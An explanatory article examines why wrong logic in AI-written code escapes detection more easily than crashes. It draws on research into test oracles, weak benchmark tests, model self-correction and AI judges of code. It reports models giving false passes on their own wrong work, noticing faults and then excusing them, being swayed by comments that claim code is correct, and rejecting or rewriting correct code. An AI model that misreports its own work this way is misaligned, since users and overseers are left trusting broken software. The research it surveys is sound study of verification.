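# Why AI-generated code with incorrect logic is harder to catch than code that throws errors

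## How a program can fail with and without an error message

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs from a description in ordinary English. Many also work as agents, which write a file, run it, read the output and edit the file again. Like programs written by people, these programs contain faults, which can cause two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the computer stops and prints an error message, either because it cannot interpret the code or because something goes wrong partway through a run. In a silent failure, the program runs to the end and returns a wrong answer. The cause is usually a logic error, which means that the code is valid and runs but does not do what someone asked for.

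A short Python function can illustrate both kinds of failure. The function is meant to find the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value when the numbers are sorted.

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The second line sorts the list. The third halves the list's length, drops any remainder and returns the element at that position. Python counts positions from 0, so for a list of three numbers the position is 1, which holds the middle number, and the code looks right.

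### The stages at which a fault can show

Before Python runs any of a program, its parser reads the text of the file and works out its grammar. If the last line of the function is missing its closing square bracket, the parser stops and prints the line number, a copy of the line with an arrow under one character, and the message `SyntaxError: '[' was never closed`. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, explains that the arrow marks the earliest point where the parser detected the error, and that the mistake itself can be just before it. In the tutorial's example, the arrow points to the word `print`, but the error is a missing colon before that word.

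In languages such as Java and Rust, a type checker then confirms that each operation receives a kind of data it can handle, which rules out errors such as dividing a word by two. Python omits this step, but programmers can run a separate tool for it. If the programmer labels the median function as taking a list of numbers and returning a number, the tool will report any call that passes the function a word instead. It won't report an error in the function as printed above, because the function returns a number even when its answer is wrong.

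Next comes the run itself. Restore the bracket and misspell `ordered` as `orderd` in the last line. The grammar is fine, so the file loads without any message, and the fault shows only when some other code calls the function and execution arrives at the bad line. Python then prints a traceback, a list of the calls that led to the error:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "median.py", line 5, in <module>
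    print(median([3, 1, 2]))
          ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
  File "median.py", line 3, in median
    return orderd[len(ordered) // 2]
           ^^^^^^
NameError: name 'orderd' is not defined. Did you mean: 'ordered'?
```

This message gives the kind of error, the line and the misspelled word, and recent versions of Python even suggest the correction. But it appears only if Python runs that line. If the misspelling were in a branch that only handles some rare input, the program could run for months before anyone saw a traceback. The correctly spelled function also contains an error that appears only on certain input. When it is called on an empty list, it looks for an element that does not exist, and Python stops with an `IndexError`.

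A program that never finishes is a borderline case. It prints nothing, so whoever runs it has to pick a time limit and treat anything slower as a failure. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), an experiment on language models that repair their own code, allowed 15 seconds per test.

The function as it stands correctly returns 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, but it returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The usual convention for a list of even length is to average the two middle values, which here gives 2.5. Python prints no error message, and the caller goes on computing with the wrong number. Neither the parser nor the interpreter could have compared 3 with 2.5, because 2.5 appears nowhere in the program and someone has to supply it.

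### Why crashes need one detector and wrong logic needs many

Whether 3 is wrong depends on the specification, the statement of what the program must do. The documentation of Python's *statistics* module specifies that `median` returns the average of the two middle values. The module also has a `median_high` function, which returns the larger of the two, and the three lines above do that correctly for every non-empty list. So a reader who has only the body of the function, without its name or the request behind it, cannot tell whether it contains a fault.

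Given an empty list, Python's `statistics` module raises an error, but the median exercise on the site Invent with Python requires the special value `None`. A function that stops with an error on an empty list is therefore acceptable under the first specification and wrong under the second.

Software testers call anything that can say whether an output is right for a given input an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey from 2015, give the idea a formal shape. An oracle *D* takes a record of what went into a program and what came out, and returns true (acceptable) or false. It may return nothing for some records. Beside it they set an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. Two properties of *D* then matter:

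- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts really is right. An unsound oracle gives false passes: it reports no fault although the code is wrong.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right. An incomplete oracle gives false alarms.

In general, every practical oracle gives some false alarms or some false passes. An oracle that passes any program that ends without an error message gives few false alarms, since a correct program seldom crashes, but it also passes every silent failure.

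Crash detection needs no setup. Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle, one that needs no specification or knowledge of the subject and applies to nearly all programs. Python requires every open bracket to be closed and every name to have a value before the program uses it. These rules apply to a payroll system as much as to a median function, so the people who maintain Python can write the checks once for everybody. The rule about averaging the two middle values is specific to the median function, so somebody has to write an oracle for it, and then a different one for the next function. If a random testing tool runs the median function on random lists all night and checks only for crashes, it will soon try the empty list and report the crash. It will also try thousands of lists of even length, get wrong answers for most of them and report nothing.

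There are exceptions at the edges. A crash can be acceptable behaviour, and Barr and colleagues mention systems whose purpose is to find crashes.

In *No Room for Bugs*, Joe Hellerstein (2026) draws the same distinction between universal properties, which every program should have, and what he calls arbitrary properties, which are the rules of one particular program. Universal properties include type safety and freedom from data races (two parts of a program changing the same data at once). An example of an arbitrary property is "every voter can only vote once". Designers of programming languages can enforce universal properties by having the compiler refuse any program that might break them, as Rust does for many memory errors, and they can add more of these properties over time. But they cannot know in advance the rules of a particular program, such as one that counts votes.

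Hellerstein's distinction between universal properties and program-specific rules does not exactly match the one between loud and silent failures. A data race, for example, breaks a universal property but may produce a wrong total with no error message. The match is closer for program-specific rules, because breaking one produces no message unless someone has written a check for it.

*Introducing TanStack Oracles* (Mathews, 2026) gives a typical example from Headroom, a library Mathews maintains for web page headers that respond to scrolling. Headroom has a rule that the wrapper around the header must match the header's height as the contents change. In an earlier version, when a header grew, the wrapper kept reserving space for the old height, so the header covered the text below it. The code ran without an error. The bug turned up after Mathews wrote the rule in a form that a tool could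 test and the tool tried many sequences of changes to the header.

Such oracles have long been hard to get. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" in practice when no oracle exists for them or when working out the right answer by other means would take too much effort. This is now called the test oracle problem. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 76 concern implicit oracles such as crash detection. Most of the rest cover ways to derive an oracle from a formal specification, documentation, or an earlier version of the program. When these methods fail, a person has to judge the output.

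Metamorphic testing can detect wrong answers without knowing the right ones, by checking relations that must hold between two runs. Shuffling a list should leave its median unchanged, and adding 10 to every number should raise the median by 10. The faulty function passes both checks. Reversing the sign of every number should also reverse the sign of the median, but the function gives 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and −2 for `[-1, -2, -3, -4]`, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong. A person who knew what a median is still had to supply that relation. A mathematical proof that a program is correct needs the same kind of input because, as Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, verifying a property requires having a property to verify.

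### Why passing tests do not show that a program is right

The usual oracle is a test, which pairs an input with the output that somebody expects. Invent with Python supplies a set of tests for its median exercise, written as Python `assert` statements. Each one stops the program with an `AssertionError` if its condition is false. A wrong result that would otherwise go unreported then produces an error message, because a person worked out the right answer beforehand and wrote it into the test.

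The set contains 1,004 checks, counting each pass through a loop that shuffles the same nine numbers 1,000 times. The faulty function passes 1,002 of them. It crashes on the empty list, and on a list of ten numbers it returns 6 where the test expects 5.5. Without those two checks, the function would pass every test and still be wrong on every list of even length whose two middle values differ. The thousand shuffles add almost nothing because they all reorder the same odd-length list.

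Measuring how much of the code the tests execute would not help here either. A single call on `[3, 1, 2]` executes every line of the function. The fault is a missing case, so the function has no line for it that could show up as untested.

A median function accepts an unlimited number of lists, but a test set contains finitely many. For any test set, one can write a program that gives the expected answers on those inputs and wrong answers on all others. Gurfinkel's lecture slides, *W13 Review*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's verdict that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". This is logically correct, though perhaps too gloomy for daily work, where well-chosen tests make many faults unlikely.

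The benchmarks that researchers use to score AI-written code can miss faults that raise no error during testing. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a proposed change solves it. One report is a request for Django, a framework for building websites, to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The password has to be text, so a correct change converts it first. The benchmark's test tried only the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so 25 changes that left out the conversion passed. Those changes would raise an error if the password were stored as a number, but no test supplied one.

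Yu and colleagues then built stronger tests. They had a language model write deliberately wrong changes that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 changes from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of the 2,184 changes may be correct, because tests written this way can be too strict, although the procedure includes steps to loosen any that reject correct work. *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites a similar drop of 15–20% in pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP, two simpler benchmarks made up of short Python exercises, when a project called EvalPlus strengthened their tests.

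### Hidden tests and pass rates

Nearly all experiments on AI-written code count a program as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the model never sees. The pass rate is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test, so a program that passes most of them still counts as a failure. Researchers call this rate pass@1 when the model gets one attempt at each problem. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one changes the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and Arimbur advises caution with differences below about 2 points.

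Experiments differ in what the model learns from the tests, and this matters a good deal for judging whether models can find their own mistakes. In Arimbur's set-up, the model first sees only the opening line of a function and a description of its purpose. If its program fails, the model receives the error message from the tests and tries again, up to four times. The model can tell from an `AssertionError` in that message that the code ran but gave a wrong answer, which is the kind of error models repaired least often. The later pass rates therefore measure how well a model does with feedback from the tests, and are weak evidence of what the same model would have noticed alone.

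To study that, researchers have to judge whether a solution is right separately from whether the agent thinks it is. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, do this for agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They rebuild the state of the computer at the moment an agent first has a complete solution and run the official tests on it. Separately, they record what the agent concluded from its self-check, which is any test or inspection of its own work. If the solution is wrong, the self-check either detects the error or gives a false pass. If the solution is right, the self-check either correctly passes it or raises a false alarm. Because the official tests serve as the ground truth, a wrong solution that passes them is counted as right.

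## The view that models need outside evidence to find their own wrong logic

Suppose a model has written the three-line median function and someone asks it to check its work. The function runs, so there is no traceback. The model has the request, the code and what it learned in training, just as it did when it made the mistake. On this view, rereading the code seldom reveals the fault, and a reliable correction needs evidence from outside the model, such as a failed test, an answer from a trusted source or feedback from someone who knows how to calculate a median.

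In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer at once. One possible reason is that checking can be easier than solving, as with a sudoku. Another is that a second pass gives the model more computation. Experiments are therefore needed to settle whether models can correct their own reasoning.

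### Early experiments on self-correction

Earlier in 2023, several research groups had reported large gains from asking a model to criticise its answer and try again. Huang and colleagues noticed that two of these methods used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model kept trying until its answer was right, so it never had the chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

They ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

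| Model and question set | First answer, % right | Reviews with the answer key | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA is probably a special case, because the wrong options in that set are plausible and a request to look for problems nudges the model towards another option. The mathematics result is better evidence. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its score above that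 of its first answers. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

In the same paper, three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K after producing nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Reviewing an answer uses computation that could have gone into new attempts, so the fair comparison for a model that repairs its code is resampling, which means asking for a new solution without using the old one.

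None of these questions involved programming, and the models are several generations old, but the general issue is still open. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites a 2024 survey that found no consensus that models reliably fix their own mistakes without an external signal.

### Wrong programs that pass weak checks

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, took the issue to code. They studied what they called counterfeits: programs that a model wrote, that are wrong, and that still get through some weak check. Three open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) wrote many solutions to each problem in three collections. The filter differed by collection:

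- For HumanEval, a wrong program counted as a counterfeit if it passed at least 10% of the strengthened EvalPlus tests.
- For LeetCode, a site of interview exercises, it had to receive the verdict "Wrong Answer", which excludes programs that crashed or ran out of time.
- For ODEX, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, it only had to be short and grammatical.

The LeetCode filter comes closest to selecting silent failures. Some of the ODEX counterfeits might well have crashed if anyone had run them. From the programs that passed the filters, Gu and colleagues built 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs each, with five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem.

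In the first of three tasks, a model received a problem and one program and had to judge whether the program was correct. Guessing would score 50%. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 scored about 60%, and they did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits because they tended to label any program correct. GPT-4 scored about 80% and did not show this bias. A model was no better at judging programs for problems it could solve easily.

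The second task removed the problem statement and asked the model to predict a program's output from only its code and an input. When Gu and colleagues looked separately at the inputs on which a counterfeit goes wrong, accuracy was far lower. Models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output that a *correct* program would have given, in some cases more often than they predicted the actual output. In the median example, this would mean predicting 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` when the code returns 3. GPT-4 made this mistake less often. In one case, the program began by returning `False` for any text that contains a closing bracket. Given the text `()`, GPT-4 reasoned that the closing bracket came after an opening one and so did not trigger the rule. A sensible bracket checker would behave that way, but this program has no such exception.

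For the third task, the model was told that a program was wrong, but not how, and had to repair it. Even with this piece of outside evidence, repair succeeded less often than resampling in most settings. The best case was DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, where repair beat resampling on 35 of 81 problems. The comparison somewhat favors resampling, because Gu and colleagues kept only problems for which they had at least five correct programs, so a new attempt had a fair chance of success. Still, it is odd that a model does worse when it has a nearly correct program and knows it is wrong than when it starts again.

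These models are now old, and GPT-4 was tested on only part of the data and on none of its own counterfeits. The gap between 60% and 80% also shows that the difficulty was already shrinking in 2024. The experiment is probably still useful mainly for the kinds of mistake it recorded, since some of them recur in much stronger models.

### How a checker can miss the fault in the median function

One explanation is that the checker relies on what the code is meant to do rather than what it does. The name `median`, the call to `sorted` and the division of the length by two all indicate the function's purpose. A model that recognises this pattern can assume the function returns the correct median without working out that 4 // 2 is 2 and that position 2 holds the number 3. The wrong output predictions that Gu and colleagues recorded fit this explanation well.

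Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested the idea by changing only the names in programs, which does not affect their outputs. In a first trial, the share of outputs that a model predicted correctly fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues think that familiar names trigger memorised patterns. Some of the drop may instead occur because names like `var1` and `var2` are harder to keep apart, as they are for people.

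The same error appears in a realistic case from Django. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had a model compare two changes meant to print a year as two digits. One called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. The model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and judged the changes equivalent. But the file defines its own `format`, which takes a date, so the call fails with an error. Comments can mislead models in a similar way. According to *CodeCrash* (2025), models use plausible but false comments as shortcuts when they predict outputs, although newer and larger models do so less.

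A different explanation is that the checker repeats the writer's misreading of the task, so even a careful check misses the error. If a model takes "median" to mean the element halfway along the sorted list, it will expect 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, see 3 and approve. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts at programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and break. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the reference calculations the agent used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or an error.

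One of Gu and colleagues' examples complicates this account. The task was to decide whether every opening bracket has a corresponding closing one. GPT-3.5 approved a program that only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and so would accept `><`. When asked to write the function itself, GPT-3.5 correctly required the closing bracket to come later, so it seems to have picked up the misreading from the program it was checking.

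Models may also miss wrong logic because fluent code looks right. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and wrong solutions to 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, then changed them only in ways that didn't affect correctness. Adding a comment that declared the code correct lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 65.3%. Adding an unused function made some models more lenient and others stricter. These results show that features irrelevant to correctness can change a model's verdict. They are only indirect evidence about tidy, ordinary code, because the models tested are old and most functions have no comment declaring them correct.

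Finally, a checker can find a fault and then excuse it. GPT-4 noticed that one program in Gu and colleagues' collection ignored capital letters, then called the program correct on the assumption that capitals would not matter. Ugare and Chandra list the same behaviour among the remaining errors of Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, which sometimes spotted a difference between two changes and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The same could happen with the median function. Returning the larger middle value is correct for `median_high`, so a checker could describe the code's behaviour accurately and still pass it. A failed test would show that the behaviour is wrong here, which is a large part of the case for outside evidence.

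### Whether a second model helps

When a model misses an error in its own program, other models tend to miss it too. Gu and colleagues had models judge and trace one another's code and found no sign that any model did worse on its own programs, which suggests that habits particular to each model aren't the cause. Wrong programs that looked correct were also about as hard to judge when they came from weak models as when they came from strong ones.

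Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often models make such mistakes on the same programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote solutions to 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and hidden tests showed which were wrong. Three models then judged each program without seeing any test results. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong program about 7% of the time. The actual rate was 16.4%, which is 2.38 times as high.

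Zhou explains the excess with a short piece of probability. Let *s* stand for how plausible a wrong program looks, and let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the chance that judge *i* accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept a program that looks more plausible, then

E[*q*₁(*s*) *q*₂(*s*) *q*₃(*s*)] ≥ E[*q*₁(*s*)] · E[*q*₂(*s*)] · E[*q*₃(*s*)],

where E is the average over all wrong programs. The left side is the rate at which the three judges all accept a wrong program, and the right side is the rate one would expect from unrelated judges. To take invented numbers, suppose half the wrong programs look convincing and each judge accepts 80% of those, while the other half look clumsy and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge then accepts 45% overall. Three unrelated judges would all accept 9% of the programs, but these three accept about 26%, nearly all of them convincing ones.

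In Zhou's experiment, requiring all three judges to approve a program reduced the share of wrong programs let through to 16.4%, from 25.7% for the best single judge. But this rule also rejects more correct programs, and the improvement was much smaller than three independent judges would give. All three judges were small models, so large models would probably let through fewer wrong programs.

Zhou's other finding challenges the view that models need outside evidence. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute them. When it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, the figure fell to 1.2%, without any outside evidence. A judge that works independently and accepts only a matching answer can pass a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer, so its rate of false passes cannot exceed its own error rate, which was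 about 7% here. The model could already solve most of the problems, but the proposed answer had misled it.

Having the judge write its own solution first helped less on code, where two correct programs may look nothing alike. Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 candidate programs per problem, then measured how far its approval rate for those picks exceeded the rate at which they passed hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution first, this excess fell from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which usually got the problem wrong. The method also assumes that the judge and the writer tend to make different mistakes, which is doubtful when they are the same model. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) goes further and hides the code from the judge, which sees only the specification and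 pairs of inputs and outputs from a real run. It would have to decide, for example, whether 3 is the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 without seeing the plausible code that produced that answer.

*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) seems at first to contradict Gu and colleagues about authorship. It tested how well five models predicted the outputs of their own and each other's programs. Every model did best on its own. On HumanEval problems, DeepSeek-V3 predicted all the outputs correctly for 85.5% of its own programs but only 49% to 55% of the others'. OpenAI's o1, at its higher reasoning setting, scored 97.4% on its own and 78% to 88% on the rest. The differences were smaller on the harder LiveCodeBench problems.

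However, Gao and colleagues kept only problems that all five models had solved, so every program in the experiment was correct. All the programs for a given problem therefore behaved identically on the tests, and the advantage must come from familiar style. The experiment doesn't show whether familiarity helps a model notice a fault. Familiar code could be easier to follow, but a model could also more easily assume that it does what its author meant. Gu and colleagues included wrong programs and found no effect of authorship in either direction, but they tested much weaker models. In both experiments, models sometimes failed to trace programs they had written. GPT-4o-mini, for example, predicted all the outputs for only 55.3% of the HumanEval programs it had written correctly.

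Other evidence on authorship is mixed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own code changes as more correct than identical changes credited to another model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answering questions about medical images were more willing to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* found little such favouritism when models revised text against checkable instructions. A fresh reviewer may remove some favouritism but will not remove the blind spots that models share.

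### Stronger models judging code without running it

The best recent support for this view comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*. They asked agents whether a proposed change to a software project would pass its tests. The agents could read the project, the request and the tests, but could not run anything. One set of 200 changes came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of large programming tasks written in 2026. The researchers paired passing changes with failing ones by the same system on the same task, so that the two changes in each pair looked much alike.

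Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model from Anthropic, was right 65.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and GLM-5, an open-weight model, was right 48.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Judging by the published scores, Opus 4.8 rejected about 40 of the 100 failing changes and GLM-5 about six. Some much newer models evidently still tend to approve almost everything, as Gu and colleagues saw in the models of 2024. These figures come from single runs on 73 underlying tasks, so small differences mean little, but Opus 4.8's roughly 60 missed failures out of 100 are a large shortfall.

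Having models read code more carefully helps to some extent. Ugare and Chandra gave agents a template that required them to state a premise for each claim and trace a path for each test. On 170 difficult pairs of changes, Claude Opus 4.5 had to judge whether both changes would get the same test results, and the template raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Using the template, it found the second `format` function in Django. In a separate experiment, the agent reached 93% accuracy when it compared each change with a known correct one, but that correct change is itself outside evidence. When He and colleagues used the same template with Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, without a correct solution, accuracy was 69.0%. DeepSWE is newer and probably harder, so the missing solution accounts for only part of the difference.

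*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares a model's verdicts with a tool's on 200 warnings from bug-scanning software, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Two systems that left the final decision to GPT-5.5 dismissed 14 and 18 of the confirmed bugs. A third system had GPT-5.5 prepare a small test setup for each warning and let an analysis tool decide. It dismissed 102 of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. Bug scanners mostly look for violations of rules that apply to all programs, so this result bears on logic errors only by analogy.

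Some models make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a faulty version of over 700 short programs and asked whether each met its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs, but it rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. On MBPP it approved 6.6% of the faulty programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs to 73.2%. Across all the models, nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct programs claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it. Vague task descriptions may account for some of these false alarms. Still, a model that acts on them will rewrite working code, much as GPT-3.5 lost marks on school mathematics in 2023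 by changing correct answers.

There are signs that models contain more information about whether code is correct than their output shows. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier research that compared the numbers inside a model as it processed correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. A pattern in those numbers ranked the correct program higher, while the model's stated confidence did not. But the researchers needed programs already labelled as right or wrong to find the pattern.

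*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent result that is hardest to reconcile with this view. The researchers planted small defects, such as a reversed sign, in programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. The altered programs still ran but computed the wrong physics. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash judged validity correctly 93% of the time from reading alone, and letting it run the programs added only 1.9 percentage points. Its accuracy also held up when the researchers swapped in misleading comments or scrambled the names. However, the test covered only 32 textbook simulations, and a planted defect in a well-known equation may be easier to spot than a model's own mistake. That is one reason to look at real faults, as a December 2026 test on historical logic bugs does.

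## The view that capable models can find wrong logic on their own

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests whether a language model can work out the rules of a particular program, called invariants, from its source code and then find where the code breaks them. In a banking program, for example, moving money between two accounts should never change the total.

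Programmers leave a lot of evidence about what they meant in function names, comments, documentation and the code that calls each function. A model trained on a vast number of programs has also learned what most median functions, compressors and database queries should do. Although familiar names can lead a hasty checker to mistake the actual program for the intended one, this view holds that a careful checker can treat the same evidence as a specification and compare the code with it, so nobody has to write an oracle.

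An early attempt was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist.

### Four ways to search for a broken rule

Anthropic's researchers compared four methods. Two of them add a language model to an established testing tool, either a fuzzer or symbolic execution. A fuzzer runs code on random inputs and normally detects only crashes, so the model also supplied checks on the results. Symbolic execution replaces the input with unknowns and uses a solver to search for values that lead to a bad outcome. For a sorted list of four numbers *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c* ≤ *d*, the faulty median function returns *c*, and the solver would search for values where *c* differs from the correct median, (*b* + *c*)/2, which is the case whenever *b* < *c*.

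Agentic code review needs no such tool. The model reads the source, guesses what might be wrong and tests the guess. On the median function, a review could go like this:

1. From the name, the documentation and the code that calls the function, the model infers that an even-length list should give the average of its two middle values.
2. It looks for code that does this and finds none, because the last line always returns a single element.
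3. It picks an input on which the rule and the code should disagree, such as `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.
4. It traces or runs the code, gets 3, and compares that with the 2.5 that the rule requires.

In the fourth method, the informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove that the program is correct, and every failure of the proof points to a bug (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). For the median function, the model tries to prove that the function returns the median of every list. Let *n* be the length of the list and *k* a whole number.

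- If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n* // 2 = *k*. The sorted list has *k* elements before position *k* and *k* after it, so the function returns the middle value and the claim holds.
- If *n* = 2*k* and *k* is at least 1, then *n* // 2 is again *k*, but only *k* − 1 elements come after that position. The median is the average of the elements at positions *k* − 1 and *k*, and the function returns the second of them. The claim fails for every list in which the two differ.
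- If *n* = 0, position 0 holds nothing, and the claim fails again.

A proof has to cover every case, including those a reviewer might skip because nothing looks suspicious. But the model writes these proofs in ordinary language, so a careless step can still hide a fault. A machine-checked proof removes that risk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in this way.

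### A test on 21 historical bugs

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the main experiment. The researchers took 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png (a library for PNG images), three from the compression program zstd and one from another compressor, Brotli.

The model received the source code from before the repair and never saw the repair itself. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and scoring began only after the run ended, so it could not use the grader as a guide. A bug counted as rediscovered if some input made the old and repaired programs give different results, so the repaired program served as the oracle.

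Each method had three runs per bug in each of two conditions. The blind condition gave the model only the code, and the informed condition added the invariant that the bug violated. The model was Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
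| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution contributed less than its count of 13 bugs suggests. According to Pogorelec, the model found those bugs while reading the source, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

The model found 11 of the 21 bugs without a failed test or a statement of the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models need outside evidence to notice wrong logic. The bugs came from software that many people use and inspect. Progress has been fast. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports a score of 13 for Opus 5.5.

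Memorisation may explain some of that rise, because the bugs and their repairs are public. The researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the code, and Antipov reports that newer models had memorised some of them. Memorisation is less likely to explain the 316 other bugs that the runs found in the old versions, across all models and methods. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of these. Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127, and the models could hardly have memorised their repairs because nobody had made any.

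The increase from 8 to 21 for informal proofs is perhaps the most informative result. Given the invariant, the model produced an input that exposed each bug, so it could follow the code well enough to find the 13 bugs it had missed. It had missed them because it lacked either the invariant or a reason to look in the right place.

The informed condition cannot separate those two explanations. A supplied invariant removes the need to guess what the code should do, but it may also reveal where the fault is. If a reviewer is told that the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle values, they have only one line left to check. The supplied rule was also one that a known bug had broken. To write that rule in advance, a user would have to think of the case that the programmer forgot. Giving the model fifty correct rules, of which the code breaks only one, would better test how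 it handles an ordinary specification.

The scoring is also generous. According to Pogorelec, the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant. One revealing input among 1,000 would score the same as one precise report, so the score does not measure false alarms. This may partly explain the contrast with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 60 of 100 failing changes. In that experiment, the model had to give a single verdict on each change and could not run anything.

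### New faults in the Rust compiler and the Linux kernel

The researchers also looked for faults that nobody had reported. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any program that could access invalid memory, unless the programmer marks the code `unsafe`. According to Faisal, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that this guarantee holds, and Claude found several dozen violations in the attempt.

In one case, a five-line program takes a reference to an element of a two-dimensional array. While computing the element's index, the program also moves the inner array and frees its memory, so the reference points at freed memory. The compiler should reject the program but accepts it without an error, which is a silent failure. The fault dates from April 2019 and was still open on December 3, 2026.

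The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel does a similar job. It inspects small programs before the kernel runs them and should refuse any that could misuse memory. Claude's attempted proofs exposed more than 100 violations. Antipov describes one, present since 2020, in which the verifier applied the rule that a certain pointer is never zero to a comparison of only its lower 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero even when the full 64-bit pointer is not, so the verifier allowed a dangerous memory read that a local user could exploit to gain extra privileges. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes.

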